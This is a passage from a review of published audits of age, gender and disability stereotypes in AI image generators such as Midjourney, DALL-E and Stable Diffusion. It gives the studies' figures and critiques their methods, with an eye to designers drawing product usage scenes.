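Evaluative words also affect how old the people in generated pictures look. For *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) had people label the figures in more than 16,000 generated pictures as young, adult or senior. Flux-1, a generator from Black Forest Labs, drew seniors in 47% of the pictures for negative traits such as "ignorant" or "poor", compared with 24% for positive traits such as "smart" or "fit". It also drew more seniors in high-income roles (52%) than in low-income ones (33%). Stable Diffusion 1.5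 also drew more seniors for negative traits than for positive ones, but it drew fewer in high-income roles (16%) than in low-income ones (22%). Everyday activities may matter too. Porikli and Porikli noticed that Flux-1 drew people making sushi as younger, on average, than people making pizza.

Plitsis and colleagues searched for prompt wording that shifts the age of the person depicted. They first told a language model to write prompts for a photo of a person without mentioning age. An automatic classifier labeled 81% of the resulting figures young and 19% old. They then built prompts word by word, favoring continuations that sounded natural and that, according to a classifier reading the image model's internal activity, made the desired age more likely. This raised the young share to 91% when the target was young, and the old share to 49% when the target was old.

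Changes in wording therefore moved the share of older people from about one in ten to one in two, although the instructions ruled out any mention of age. The figures come from 100 prompts per condition, with ten pictures per prompt, and a classifier with only two age categories. Designers also don't search for skewed prompts, but someone who adds "cozy" or "sleek" to the description of the kitchen in the smartwatch prompt may change the person's age without noticing.

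### Do generators amplify bias or reproduce it?

Critics often say that generators exaggerate social imbalances. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri et al., 2022) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with US labor statistics. A classifier labeled 99% of the software developers in the pictures white, whereas 56% of US software developers identified as white.

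This comparison shows that the output is more skewed than the workforce, but not why. The training pictures may already have been more skewed than the workforce, or the model may have added to the skew. To separate the two possibilities, Seshadri and colleagues measured how much farther the share of women was from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training pictures. If women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the output, the distances are 25 and 40 points, so the model has amplified the skew by 15 points.

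The researchers generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts and 62 occupations. The result depended heavily on which training pictures they used for comparison. The table gives the averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Training pictures or prompts used | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All pictures whose captions mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those whose captions don't mention gender | 8.66 |
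| Only those whose captions most resemble the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The paradox in the paper's title is that a model trained to match its data appears to exaggerate it. Much of this happens because only some captions mention gender, and the images with those captions differ from the rest. In the paper's example, women are 40% of the engineers when the caption mentions gender but only 10% when it doesn't. A prompt for "an engineer" doesn't mention gender either, so a model that draws 10% women is matching that part of the data.

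The 0.68 is a lower limit, because people don't write prompts that copy training captions. Most of those captions also mentioned gender, so the model only had to follow them. Amplification was 2.05 points for captions that didn't. Other clues in a detailed caption, such as a beard or a dress, leave guidance little to exaggerate. Short prompts contain fewer such clues, which may be why they still showed some amplification after both restrictions. Seshadri and colleagues also point to the text encoder as a possible source, which they couldn't examine because its training data are not public.

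The two studies are compatible, because Stable Diffusion can reproduce its training material fairly closely and still produce images that are more skewed than the real world. The two causes need different remedies, since better captions would help with the first and lower guidance with the second.

For age, only some of the possible causes have direct evidence. Park and colleagues tested the system prompt and found that it contributed little. In Spennemann's images of curators, the model drew young people when the rewritten prompt named no age, and Plitsis and colleagues showed that changing the wording alone can change the result. The evidence on uneven captions concerns gender in two early versions of Stable Diffusion, and the clearest evidence on guidance comes from images of colored digits. Applying either finding to age is plausible but conjectural. The smartwatch user may look young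 because older people rarely appeared with devices in published pictures, but this is also conjecture, because AARP counted the pictures and did not study any generator.

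## Who appears in everyday scenes, and what changes when the prompt says "older person"?

When a prompt describes an everyday activity and mentions only "a person", the generators in published audits mostly draw adults under 40. Adding "older" reliably produces older figures. In Midjourney, it also makes most of them men and puts them in darker scenes. The audits' findings are consistent that older people are missing, but vary more on how generators portray those they do draw.

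### "A person" in 91 everyday activities

The most detailed evidence on everyday scenes comes from Linares-Lanzman and colleagues, who audited Midjourney 6.1. They compiled 91 activities from European time-use surveys and a study of older adults' leisure. For each activity, they wrote one prompt about "a person" and one about "an older person", with no other details about the figure. They avoided "elderly" because it often suggests frailty, and "old people" because it can sound blunt.

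Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers generated eight photorealistic images for each prompt, or 728 per wording and 1,456 in total. LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model, sorted the people in the images into seven age bands. The table compares the results with United Nations figures for the world's adults. Some columns don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Age band | Images of "a person" | World's adults | Images of "an older person" |
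|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| 25 to 34 | 69% | 20% | 0% |
| 35 to 44 | 9% | 18% | 0% |
| 45 to 54 | 2% | 15% | 0% |
| 55 to 64 | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| 65 to 79 | 5% | 11% | 73% |
| 80 or over | 0% | 3% | 26% |

By total variation distance, about half the age-neutral images (0.49) would have to show someone from another age band to match the world's adults.

Midjourney drew mostly young adults. People aged 65 or over appeared about a third as often as they would in a representative set. People aged 45 to 64 were even more underrepresented, making up 28% of the world's adults but only 2% of the images. A team designing for 50-year-olds therefore has as much reason to specify an age as a team designing for 80-year-olds.

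The percentages describe a selected set of images. Before the analysis, three of the researchers checked every image. If a face was hard to see, the style wasn't realistic or the activity was missing, they reworded the prompt and generated the image again. They don't say how many images they replaced, so the original mix of ages is unknown. The selection may also have affected the two prompt wordings differently. Midjourney often drew the age-neutral figures from behind, at least in household tasks, so requiring a visible face would reject more of those images.

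LLaVA's labels are also uncertain, because the researchers don't report how often the labels matched a person's judgment. But Midjourney's Describe tool gave a similar result. In its descriptions of the 728 age-neutral images, it used words for youth 203 times and words for old age 30 times, or about 4%, which is close to LLaVA's 5%.

Two of the researchers had found the same pattern in an earlier test. In *Latet anguis in herba*, Linares-Lanzman and Rosales (2024) generated 808 Midjourney images of 101 activities in August 2024. When the prompt gave no age, 57% of the figures looked 25 to 34 and 2.5% looked 65 to 79. The activities and prompt wording differed from those in the later audit, so the shortage of older people doesn't depend on one set of prompts. Both studies used short prompts to bring out Midjourney's defaults, and more detailed prompts may give different results.

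### What else changes when the prompt says "older"

Linares-Lanzman and colleagues used the same activities in both prompt wordings, so they could check which other features changed along with age. The table combines LLaVA's labels with counts of words in the descriptions that Midjourney wrote.

| Feature | "A person" | "An older person" |
|---|---|---|
| Men (LLaVA) | 48% | 67% |
| White (LLaVA) | 30% | 51% |
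| Asian (LLaVA) | 30% | 18% |
| Black (LLaVA) | 9% | 0% |
| Other race (LLaVA) | 32% | 32% |
| Positive expression (LLaVA) | 46% | 25% |
| Brightness, where 1 is brightest (LLaVA) | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| "T-shirt" (descriptions) | 222 | 105 |
| "Sweater" (descriptions) | 46 | 130 |
| "Glasses" (descriptions) | 123 | 272 |
| Words for hairstyles (descriptions) | 65 | 5 |

The gender result is the most secure. Women make up about 56% of the world's people aged 65 or over, but only a third of Midjourney's older figures. The descriptions show the same imbalance, with 479 words for men and 297 for women. In the earlier test, 70% of the older figures were men, while 55% of the age-neutral ones were women. A designer who asks for an older user of a blood-pressure monitor will therefore usually get a man.

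The results for race are harder to interpret. LLaVA labeled none of the 728 older figures Black, whereas about 65 would have been labeled Black if the share had stayed at 9%. But it labeled about a third of all the figures "other", which could include some dark-skinned people. The older figures were more often white in both tests, but the shares changed a great deal between them. White people made up 63% of the age-neutral figures and 90% of the older ones in August 2024, compared with 30% and 51% a few months later. The size of the difference and the absence of Black older people may depend on the prompts, the version of Midjourney and the labels.

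Linares-Lanzman and colleagues interpret the older figures' clothes as signs of vulnerability and decline because they included more sweaters, jackets and scarves, and fewer T-shirts. Clothing is weak evidence for that. Glasses are no clearer, because older people need them more often, and the audit didn't compare its count with how many older people actually wear them. The drop in words for hairstyles, such as "ponytail" and "bun", may be more meaningful. Either Midjourney gave older people plainer hair or its Describe tool mentioned their hairstyles less often, and in both cases the older figures came across as having less personal style.

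LLaVA and Midjourney's descriptions disagree about smiling, and they also disagree about the word "happy", which appears in the descriptions 81 times for the older figures and 39 times for the age-neutral ones. But LLaVA labeled only 1% of the expressions negative for either prompt wording, so neither measure shows that the older figures look sad.

The researchers also describe differences in posture and framing. In household tasks, for example, the age-neutral figures were slim, upright and busy, usually in a long shot. The older ones were slightly hunched and more passive, and frontal close-ups made their wrinkles visible. Linares-Lanzman and Rosales described older figures as seated and tired, and some as having trouble moving. These observations matter most for a usage scene, because they concern whether the person operates the product, and a close-up leaves little room for the product.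 The researchers give examples of these differences but don't count them.

Other generators may portray older people differently. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ageism*, Kamelski and Klinge (2024) interpreted 200 images of older people from several models and found portrayals ranging from "an uncanny idealism" to fragility. A team that switches generators to avoid frail figures could get implausibly perfect ones instead.

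### Everyday technology in ChatGPT

The Midjourney audit covered daily life in general. In *Designed to exclude?* (2025), De Ninno, Melis and Belotti chose activities that involve technology because they expected these to bring out age and gender stereotypes more easily. Their 36 activities covered housework, money, leisure, well-being, travel and education. Some involved newer technology, such as investing in cryptocurrency or charging an electric car, and others older technology, such as listening to a match on the radio. The prompts, written in Italian, asked for a realistic image with a clearly visible face and did not specify age or gender.

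The researchers used ChatGPT-4o, which at the time passed its requests to DALL-E 3, and submitted each prompt in three kinds of chat:

- In one, they kept all the activities on a topic together and discussed each picture with ChatGPT.
- In another, they also grouped the activities by topic but only asked for pictures.
- In the last, they opened a new chat for every activity, so that earlier pictures couldn't affect later ones.

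This produced 108 images containing 156 people. Of the figures shown alone, 73 were men and 6 were women. Three more figures looked like mannequins, and the researchers could not identify their gender. They classed 140 of the 156 people as young. The other 16 were six men shown alone, eight men in groups and two women in groups. No older woman was the main character of any image.

Even the figure of 16 overstates how many older people appeared. De Ninno and colleagues explain that most of the main characters they counted as older looked like men in their forties or fifties. They describe one exception, for the prompt "Having the newspaper read aloud by Alexa" (Amazon's voice assistant). In one chat, this prompt produced a man in his sixties or seventies holding a newspaper, with the voice assistant nearby. In another, it produced a man in his thirties or forties in a short-sleeved shirt and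 shorts.

The researchers think the older man appeared because the prompt combined two stereotypes, that older people read newspapers and that voice assistants are for people who can't manage alone. The same prompt also produced a younger man, so one picture of an older man is weak evidence for this explanation. Both pictures also make a more basic error about the product, showing the man reading the newspaper himself when the prompt asked for the assistant to read it aloud.

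ChatGPT's explanations don't establish why the people in the images looked as they did. It described the younger Alexa user as 58 years old and a man doing yoga as a woman between 30 and 40. It estimated that a man pictured listening to the radio was about 48, and mentioned nostalgia for radio in its explanation. These answers show which ages ChatGPT associates with a device in its text, but the images may have turned out as they did for other reasons.

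The study can't show that technology made the figures young either, because it included no comparable activities without technology. Midjourney drew mostly young adults for ordinary activities too. Both generators were biased toward youth, but only ChatGPT was biased toward men. Women made up 52% of the figures Midjourney drew for age-neutral prompts but only 8% of the men and women ChatGPT drew alone.

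### How many older people use such technology?

Young people do use some technologies more, so some of the youthfulness in these pictures could be accurate. Lazar and colleagues cite British figures showing that about three in four people aged 65 or over had internet access at home in 2023. In a country where 22% of adults are 65 or over, that age group would then make up about 17% of adults with home internet, even if every younger adult had it. At that rate, about 19 of the 108 ChatGPT images would have had an older main character, whereas De Ninno and colleagues describe one who looked over 60.

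Home internet access is only a rough guide to who uses a particular product. A share of 17% is probably too high for cryptocurrency investors. It may well be too low for people who book a doctor's appointment by phone or listen to sport on the radio, two activities on the researchers' list. Waiting for a bus and mopping a floor don't require internet access.

These figures also affect what a picture of an older person should show. Older people commonly use laptops, but some older customers have no internet connection. A set of pictures could show both, for example one person paying a bill online and another paying at the post office.

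### Prompts about social exclusion

The situations a researcher chooses can affect how vulnerable older people look in an audit. Allen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Age bias in artificial intelligence (AI)*, asked Midjourney for "old person" and "young person" with 19 keywords from a framework that describes how older people become excluded from society. The keywords included "healthcare services", "transport and mobility", "housing", "sidewalk" and "common consumer goods" (Allen, 2025, *Age Representations in Generative AI Art from MidJourney*).

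Each keyword produced 12 images for each age, 456 in total. *Art, aging, and artificial intelligence* (2024), a later summary of the study, gives the total as 465, probably a transposition of two digits. Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis program, measured the images.

| Measure | "Old person" | "Young person" |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 46.5 | 60.5 |
| Average sharpness | 58.6 | 72.6 |
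| Wearing glasses | 56% | 12% |
| Smiling | 16% | 6% |

The difference in brightness supports the later Midjourney audit's result, even though the two studies used different measuring tools. The researchers also interpreted 76 randomly chosen images. They often associated the older figures with nostalgia, vulnerability and being alone, citing vintage clothes, worn objects and worried faces. The younger figures had bright clothes, digital devices and confident expressions.

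The prompts for both ages used the same keywords, so the keywords alone can't explain why the older figures looked different. But they may have increased the difference. "Healthcare services" suggests a patient, and a generator may make an older patient look more ill than a younger one. The keywords leave out much of ordinary life, such as cooking, hobbies and paid work. The results therefore apply to older people in situations where researchers already expected them to be at a disadvantage. Every prompt named an age, so the study can't show how often older people appear when no age is given.

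Rekognition, a third measure of mood, detected more smiles among Midjourney's older figures. This agrees with Midjourney's descriptions but not with LLaVA, which detected fewer positive expressions. Allen and colleagues interpret the smiles as bias because they fit a stereotype of older people as warm but less capable, whereas Linares-Lanzman and colleagues count fewer positive expressions as a less favorable portrayal. If both more and fewer smiles count as bias, smiling can't test whether a generator is biased. A better test would be whether the older person in the picture is using the device.

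### Newer models and scenes of accidents

The results so far come from generators of 2023 to early 2025. For their study of bystanders, Tang and colleagues tested seven mostly newer models, including GPT Image 1.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Seedream 5. They asked for six kinds of emergency: a drowning, a fall on a subway platform, a fall in a city street, an apartment fire, a car accident and a flood. The prompts also asked for the reaction of a nearby person. When the prompts named no age, the models produced this mix:

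| Apparent age | Person in danger | Nearest bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 35.1% | 37.3% |
| Middle-aged | 57.0% | 59.3% |
| Older | 7.9% | 3.4% |

Older people were rare in both roles. Their share of the people in danger was especially low given that two of the six scenes showed falls, which injure many older people.

Middle-aged people were the largest group, whereas they were almost absent in the Midjourney audit. The two studies used different models and scenes, and prompts about a drowning or a fire may produce older figures than prompts about making breakfast. Tang and colleagues also don't say where "young" ends and "middle-aged" begins. If a 35-year-old counts as middle-aged, part of the difference comes from the labels.

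The researchers also generated ordinary scenes for comparison. Across the seven models combined, ages were less skewed in these scenes, with a Demographic Bias Score of 0.11 compared with 0.18 in emergencies. Product designers would be more interested in the ordinary scenes, but the study gives the shares of each age group only for emergencies, so it's not clear which group was missing from the ordinary ones.

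All seven models drew a skewed mix of ages in emergency scenes. Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.1-dev, the two models with openly available weights, both scored about 0.38 for age skew, close to the maximum of 0.44, so almost everyone they drew belonged to a single age group. The other five, which companies run as online services, did better, scoring between 0.21 and 0.26, but they still drew few older people.

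Tang and colleagues also specified the bystander's age in some prompts and recorded how often the bystander helped. They write that middle-aged people were the most likely to help, but their table gives a higher rate for older people (64.9%) than for middle-aged people (61.6%) or young people (55.6%).

The researchers' score for unequal helping can't resolve the disagreement, because recalculating it from the three rates gives the published value of 1.85% even if the labels for older and middle-aged people are swapped. Either way, older bystanders helped more often than young ones, by 6 to 9 percentage points. This contradicts the idea that generators always draw older people as passive. It also suggests that researchers should count what figures do in scenes of product use, where the evidence for passivity still consists of examples.

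### Mood, job titles and company

Prompts for usage scenes often include a mood, because a storyboard might begin with a frustrated person and end with a satisfied one. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested how such words affect the age of the person shown. They generated 56,000 front-facing portraits with eight openly available models from 2023 to 2025, half from Western developers and half from Chinese ones. The prompts asked for "a person", either with no emotion specified or described as happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful or disgusted.

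When the prompt had no emotion word, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces from six of the eight models. Older people were underrepresented whether Wei and colleagues compared the faces with the world's population or with that of the developers' own regions. Gender varied much more between models, with women making up 3% of the faces from one and 95% from another. When the researchers divided the faces into 24 combinations of age group, gender and race, seven of the eight rarest consisted of people aged 60 or over.

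On average across the models, the word "angry" reduced the share of people aged 20 to 39 from 80.3% to 40.4% and raised the share aged 40 to 59 from 7.5% to 53.8%. "Disgusted" had a similar but weaker effect, while "happy" changed the mix of people least. All four negative emotions also increased the share of men. Despite the paper's title, the angry faces were mostly middle-aged. At most about 6% could have been 60 or over, because the two younger groups account for the rest.

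The age labels came from FairFace, a classifier that Wei and colleagues tested on faces generated with a stated age. Most of its errors were off by one age group, and it did comparatively well on people aged 60 or over, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain a shift as large as the one for anger. But the study that found this shift used close-up portraits and stronger words than most designers would choose, and it didn't test "frustrated". Even so, if a designer generated storyboard frames separately, a middle-aged man shown with a problem might be replaced by a younger person in the frame where the product has solved it.

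Job titles affect the ages of men and women in generated images differently. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, used the image generators DALL-E 3 and Ideogram in March and April 2024 to draw people in a wide range of occupations, without giving an age in the prompts. They discarded images without a visible face and checked the remaining 602 for wrinkles and gray hair.

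| Generator | Women with wrinkles or gray hair | Men with wrinkles or gray hair |
|---|---|---|
| Ideogram | 29 of 153 (19.0%) | 62 of 138 (44.9%) |
| DALL-E 3 | 1 of 39 (2.6%) | 60 of 272 (22.1%) |

Men showed signs of aging more than twice as often as women in Ideogram's pictures and more than eight times as often in DALL-E 3's. The gap looks smaller when the two generators are combined (29.8% of men and 15.6% of women) because DALL-E 3 drew mostly men and gave few of them signs of aging. Only 4 of the 192 women had gray hair. In Ideogram's pictures, older women were more likely than younger women to wear jewelry and visible makeup.

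The researchers then added "professor" or "student" to eleven of the occupations. In both generators, about three-quarters or more of the professors had gray hair, compared with almost none of the students. Most of the professors were men, 42 of 43 in DALL-E 3 and 30 of 43 in Ideogram.

DALL-E 3 often gave older men gray hair but no wrinkles, so a classifier that looks for wrinkles could miss some of the older men whom Leppälampi and colleagues counted by eye. The study also covers systems that are now more than two years old.

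The number of people in a picture may also matter, although the evidence concerns gender and skin tone. For *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) took 25 prompts from university lecture topics, such as debugging a project or working in a team. They generated ten images per prompt with each of two recent models, GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4, and recorded the gender and skin tone of the people shown.

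Of the 134 people whom GPT Image 2 drew alone, 125 were men. All nine women were in images generated from prompts about designing user interfaces. In its group pictures, about half the people were men (240 of 460). Most of its groups also mixed skin tones, while 113 of the 134 people drawn alone had light skin. The difference was smaller for Imagen 4, which drew 87 men among 114 people on their own, and 507 men and 156 women in groups.

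Entezami and colleagues didn't record age, so it's unclear whether groups would also include more older people. The ChatGPT study gives a small hint that they might, because the only two older women in its 108 images were in groups. A usage scene normally shows one person with one product, and GPT Image 2 drew the least varied people in that kind of picture.

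## How are people drawn when the prompt mentions illness, care or disability?

Designers of health and assistive products have good reason to name a condition in the prompt, as in "a person with dementia using a pill dispenser", because the condition is often why the product exists. In published audits, such wording changed much more of the image than the condition itself. Generators drew unhappy faces far more often on people with dementia than on other people, drew "a disabled person" mostly as a wheelchair user, and often got assistive equipment wrong.

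Some of these changes may be accurate, since most people with dementia are old and many have reason to be distressed. Control prompts can show which details appear because the prompt names the condition, but several of the studies didn't use any.

### Portraits of people with dementia

*Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator's depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer's* (Osinga, Jintaganon and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-controlled evidence on dementia. They made 1,056 images, half with DALL-E 3 and half with Midjourney 6. Every prompt requested a photorealistic portrait. The control prompts specified only a person, a man or a woman, and a second group added "older" or "elderly". A third group described someone "with" or "living with" dementia or Alzheimer's disease. The second group shows how much of any difference between the control and dementia images comes from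 age alone.

A researcher who took no part in the coding renamed the files so that the four coders didn't know which prompt or generator had produced each image. The coders matched each face to reference photographs of standard expressions and counted sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise as negative. They agreed 82% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

| Faces in the portraits | Control prompts | "Older" or "elderly" | Dementia or Alzheimer's |
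|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, negative | 3.1% | 4.7% | 34.2% |
| DALL-E 3, positive | 12.4% | 36.9% | 18.7% |
| Midjourney, negative | 7.5% | 12.8% | 23.2% |

Old age barely raised the share of negative faces in DALL-E 3's portraits, but dementia raised it to eleven times the control level. In Midjourney's portraits, dementia roughly tripled it. DALL-E 3 also drew somewhat more happy faces for dementia than for the control prompts. Neutral or unreadable faces became much rarer, falling from about 85% to 47%, so the people with dementia mostly looked either distressed or cheerful. (The published group sizes for DALL-E 3 add up to 538 images instead of 528, a discrepancy too small to explain these differences.)

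Human coders labeled these faces, so the results also bear on the dispute about whether generated older people smile less. DALL-E 3's older figures looked happy three times as often as its control figures. Midjourney drew so few happy faces for any prompt that the researchers merged them with the neutral ones. Whether generated older people smile less therefore depends on the generator as well as on the labeling tool.

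Sitting was linked more to age than to dementia in DALL-E 3's portraits. The model drew 88 seated figures when the prompt said "older" or "elderly", 59 when it mentioned dementia, and 8 when it mentioned neither. Among the pictures with a recognizable setting, 84 of 85 for dementia were indoors, compared with 95 of 110 for older people and 12 of 20 for the control prompts. Most control portraits were headshots that showed neither a posture nor a room, so part of the difference between the control portraits and the others comes from how the pictures were cropped.

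None of the 1,056 images contained a cane, a walker, a hearing aid or any other assistive device. This is some evidence that generators don't automatically add a rollator to an older person, although a headshot leaves little space for one.

Wording also seemed to matter. In both generators, "with dementia" appeared to produce more negative faces than "living with dementia". DALL-E 3's portraits of people "living with Alzheimer's disease" had about as few negative faces as its portraits of older people in general, but Midjourney's did not. There were only 48 images per phrase from each generator, and Osinga and colleagues did not test these differences statistically.

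### What a one-word prompt can show

An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence and visual discourse* (Putland, Chikodzore-Paterson and Brookes, 2023), tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the single word "dementia" and no control prompts. The researchers made nine images with each of the model's 19 sampling methods, three in each of three formats, for a total of 171.

Of the 130 images with people, 107 showed one person alone, usually against a blank background. The people were overwhelmingly light-skinned and appeared to be in their seventies or older. They tended to look away or have their eyes closed, and many of the images were in muted blues or black and white. In 26 images, the brain was the most prominent part of the person's head.

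Putland and colleagues compared these features with earlier research on newspapers, stock photographs, picture books and campaign posters, and found the same themes of loss, disease and "living death". It is therefore plausible that the generator reproduced published pictures of dementia. But they generated no images for any other word, so they can't show which features came from the word "dementia".

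The same researchers return to the problem of interpretation in a 2026 chapter, *‘No fragrance of life, no essence of humanity’*. They argue that a photographer chooses to have a patient turn away from the camera, but no one composes a generated picture. In their example, a generated frog faced one way after 12 denoising steps and another way after 20, although the prompt and starting noise were the same. Whether a person's face is turned away from the viewer can therefore depend on a technical setting.

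This is one more reason to judge sets of images instead of single ones, as Putland and colleagues advise. They acknowledge that people with personal experience of dementia may interpret the same pictures differently. Their 130 pictures of people are enough to establish that this generator repeatedly draws people alone, but not to explain why.

In a comparison by Elizabeth Spencer and Tristan Spencer, DALL-E's pictures of dementia were darker and lonelier in September 2024 than in March 2024. The comparison is hard to assess because the account of it doesn't give the number of images or the exact prompts.

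*Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, by Martens, Virgin and colleagues (2025), compared pictures over time more systematically. The researchers gave DALL-E 2, which is no longer available, the same 31 short prompts in fall 2022 and again in September 2023, producing 164 images each time. A geriatrician wrote the prompts, which included "frail older adult", "dementia" and "lively old woman". Ten raters, eight of them medical students, judged each figure's gender, race, social class and expression.

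White figures were about five times as common as those of other races in both years. The average number of figures rated Asian rose from 20 to 31. Men outnumbered women, but much of that imbalance came from the researchers' prompts, which contained 12 male terms and only 5 female ones.

The numbers of positive, neutral and negative faces didn't differ significantly in either year. This doesn't support the statement by Martens and colleagues that negative emotions predominated. The study had no prompts about younger people, so it can't show whether old age changed the expressions. The researchers also excluded any younger figures that appeared, so it can't show how often DALL-E 2 failed to draw an older person. They suggest that the technology was not "learning" to portray aging better, but a released generator doesn't improve unless its developer retrains or replaces it, and they had no information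 about whether OpenAI had done so.

### Pictures of care

Images for health products may also need to show caregivers. In *How Does AI Represent Social Concepts?*, Wang, Fernandez and Vines (2025) analyzed 140 "photos of care" made with Midjourney. By default, the pictures reproduced a narrow stereotype of care and left out most forms of everyday care.

The researchers then varied the prompts. Careful prompting could reduce some of the biases, but it took specialized skills and knowledge, and the person writing the prompts had to keep questioning the results. Wang and colleagues propose a framework for working this way, but a designer who needs a storyboard frame by the end of the day is unlikely to do so.

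*What is wrong with this picture?*, a blog post from the care cooperative Equal Care Co-op, says pictures of care often show people in blue uniforms and a condescending hand on someone's shoulder, or two people sitting together and doing little. The post doesn't count how often this happens, but it suggests what could go wrong in a scene with the medication reminder. An image generator could replace the daughter who refills her father's pill box every Sunday with a uniformed nurse who has her hand on his shoulder, and leave out the refilling.

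### "A disabled person" becomes a wheelchair user

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 people with a range of disabilities judged generated pictures of disability. They found that the generators repeatedly drew the same reductive type for each disability, and they worried about the spread of existing stereotypes. The pictures often showed wheelchair users who looked sad or lonely, and the equipment was sometimes more visible than the person.

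Later studies counted how often images showed the patterns the focus groups had described. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), nearly all the images for "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. Prompts about chronic illness often produced images of people in hospital beds with their faces covered.

*Disability Representations* (2024) compared four image generators and found that nearly all the disabled people they drew were in wheelchairs, almost always manual ones. In one set of Midjourney images, everyone used a wheelchair, 78% looked sad and 70% looked "old". The study counted anyone who appeared to be 40 or over as old, so the 70% is little evidence of how older adults are depicted. Unlike the other generators, DALL-E 3 did not usually make disabled people look old or sad.

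Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) used another method to measure the default in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*. In July 2025, they made 100 images of "a person with a disability" with each of two generators, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DALL-E 3. They also made 100 images each of a blind person, a deaf person and a person with mobility impairment. They then scored how similar the images were using CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as comparable lists of numbers.

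For SDXL, the general pictures had an average similarity of 0.90 to those of mobility impairment, compared with 0.81 for blindness and 0.82 for deafness. DALL-E 3's general pictures were also most similar to those of mobility impairment, but the gaps were smaller (0.84, compared with 0.80 for blindness and 0.79 for deafness). The scores also reflect colors and backgrounds, so they are a less direct measure than counting wheelchairs.

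The largest study, *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026), covers 17 generators, including GPT Image 1 Mini and Google's Nano Banana. The researchers wrote 352 prompts and made 20 images per prompt with each generator, for a total of 119,680 images. Each prompt that mentioned a disability had a matching prompt that didn't, such as "a disabled person reading a book" and "a person reading a book". Some prompts mentioned only a person, and others added a place, an activity, or an age, gender or ethnicity.

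Software cropped each image to the main person, wrote a caption and sorted the crops into ten groups of similar-looking images. Captions in two of the groups often mentioned wheelchairs. Based on the published shares, these two groups contained about 81% of the images for "mobility impaired" and 73% of those for "disabled", compared with about 15% for "impaired" and at most a tenth for the matching prompts without a disability.

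The figure for "disabled" is too high to reflect the population. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite statistics showing that 28.7% of US adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment. So at most about 43% of disabled adults have a mobility impairment, and not all of those use a wheelchair.

The word "disabled" also made the figures older. Compared with prompts that mentioned no disability, prompts with "disabled" produced older white women 11 times as often and young white women about a third as often. Prompts with "mobility impaired" produced older white women nearly 20 times as often. Disability becomes more common with age, so a shift toward older figures is plausible. The ratios are hard to interpret, because generators draw so few older women by default that even a modest number for "disabled" would produce a large ratio.

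Sadness seems to have become less typical of these images than the wheelchair. The captions in one of the wheelchair groups typically described a smiling elderly woman, mostly in domestic or social settings. Those in the other described an elderly man with a neutral expression, usually in a public place. Tian and colleagues used software to label the faces of SDXL's blind, deaf and mobility-impaired people, and it labelled 61% positive and none negative. These studies used different methods and generators from the earlier ones, so the comparison is rough.

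Lichtenberg and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how well each image matched a text mentioning the disability. The images in the wheelchair groups matched best but were the least varied. A wheelchair makes a disability easy for CLIP to recognize, so developers who use such a score to select training pictures or compare generators would reward the stereotype.

CLIP also scored how closely the images matched descriptions of warm people, such as "friendly", and competent people, such as "confident". The images for "disabled", "impaired" and "mobility impaired" scored lowest on both. Adding an activity to the prompt raised the competence scores more than any other change. But CLIP may have learned to associate wheelchairs with incompetence, and no disabled people rated the images.

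Of these tests, the prompts with activities come closest to a usage scene, but the researchers did not count whether the disabled person was doing the activity. Putland and colleagues describe an older example that shows why this matters. When Bianchi, Kalluri and their co-authors asked DALL-E for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it drew a woman in a wheelchair listening to someone else, although it could draw a blonde woman leading one.

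### Conditions with no visible signs

Viewers can recognize a disability from a wheelchair or a white cane, but depression has no such visible sign. In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues generated 600 images of people with bipolar disorder, depression or an anxiety disorder, half with SDXL and half with DALL-E 3. An automatic system used negative words to describe the overall mood of 99% of SDXL's images and 88% of DALL-E 3's. But it labeled the person's emotion neutral in 97% of SDXL's images and 93% of DALL-E 3's, so the negative mood did not come mainly from the faces.

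Three people recruited online then looked at pairs of images, one from each generator, and chose the more negative one. They chose DALL-E 3's image in 66 of 93 judgments, the opposite of the automatic result, though agreement between the raters was only fair (kappa 0.27). Tian and colleagues think the software missed dark backgrounds, isolated figures and slumped postures, which DALL-E 3 drew more elaborately. Their explanation fits the sample images, but they did not count these features.

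The raters also compared pictures of mental illness with pictures of physical and sensory disabilities. They rated the picture of mental illness as more negative in 46 of 48 judgments for SDXL and 41 of 48 for DALL-E 3.

The researchers suggest that DALL-E 3's stronger safeguards against bias may have widened this gap by adding stereotyped detail, but their own figures show a smaller gap for DALL-E 3 than for SDXL. The automatic system labeled the overall mood negative in 99% of SDXL's pictures of mental illness and 34% of its pictures of physical and sensory disabilities, compared with 88% and 63% for DALL-E 3. The two generators also differ in their training data and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of safeguards.

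### Errors in the equipment

An image of someone using an assistive product has to show equipment that works. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* for two devices that blind people use: a guide cane, which helps detect obstacles, and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading notes in braille.

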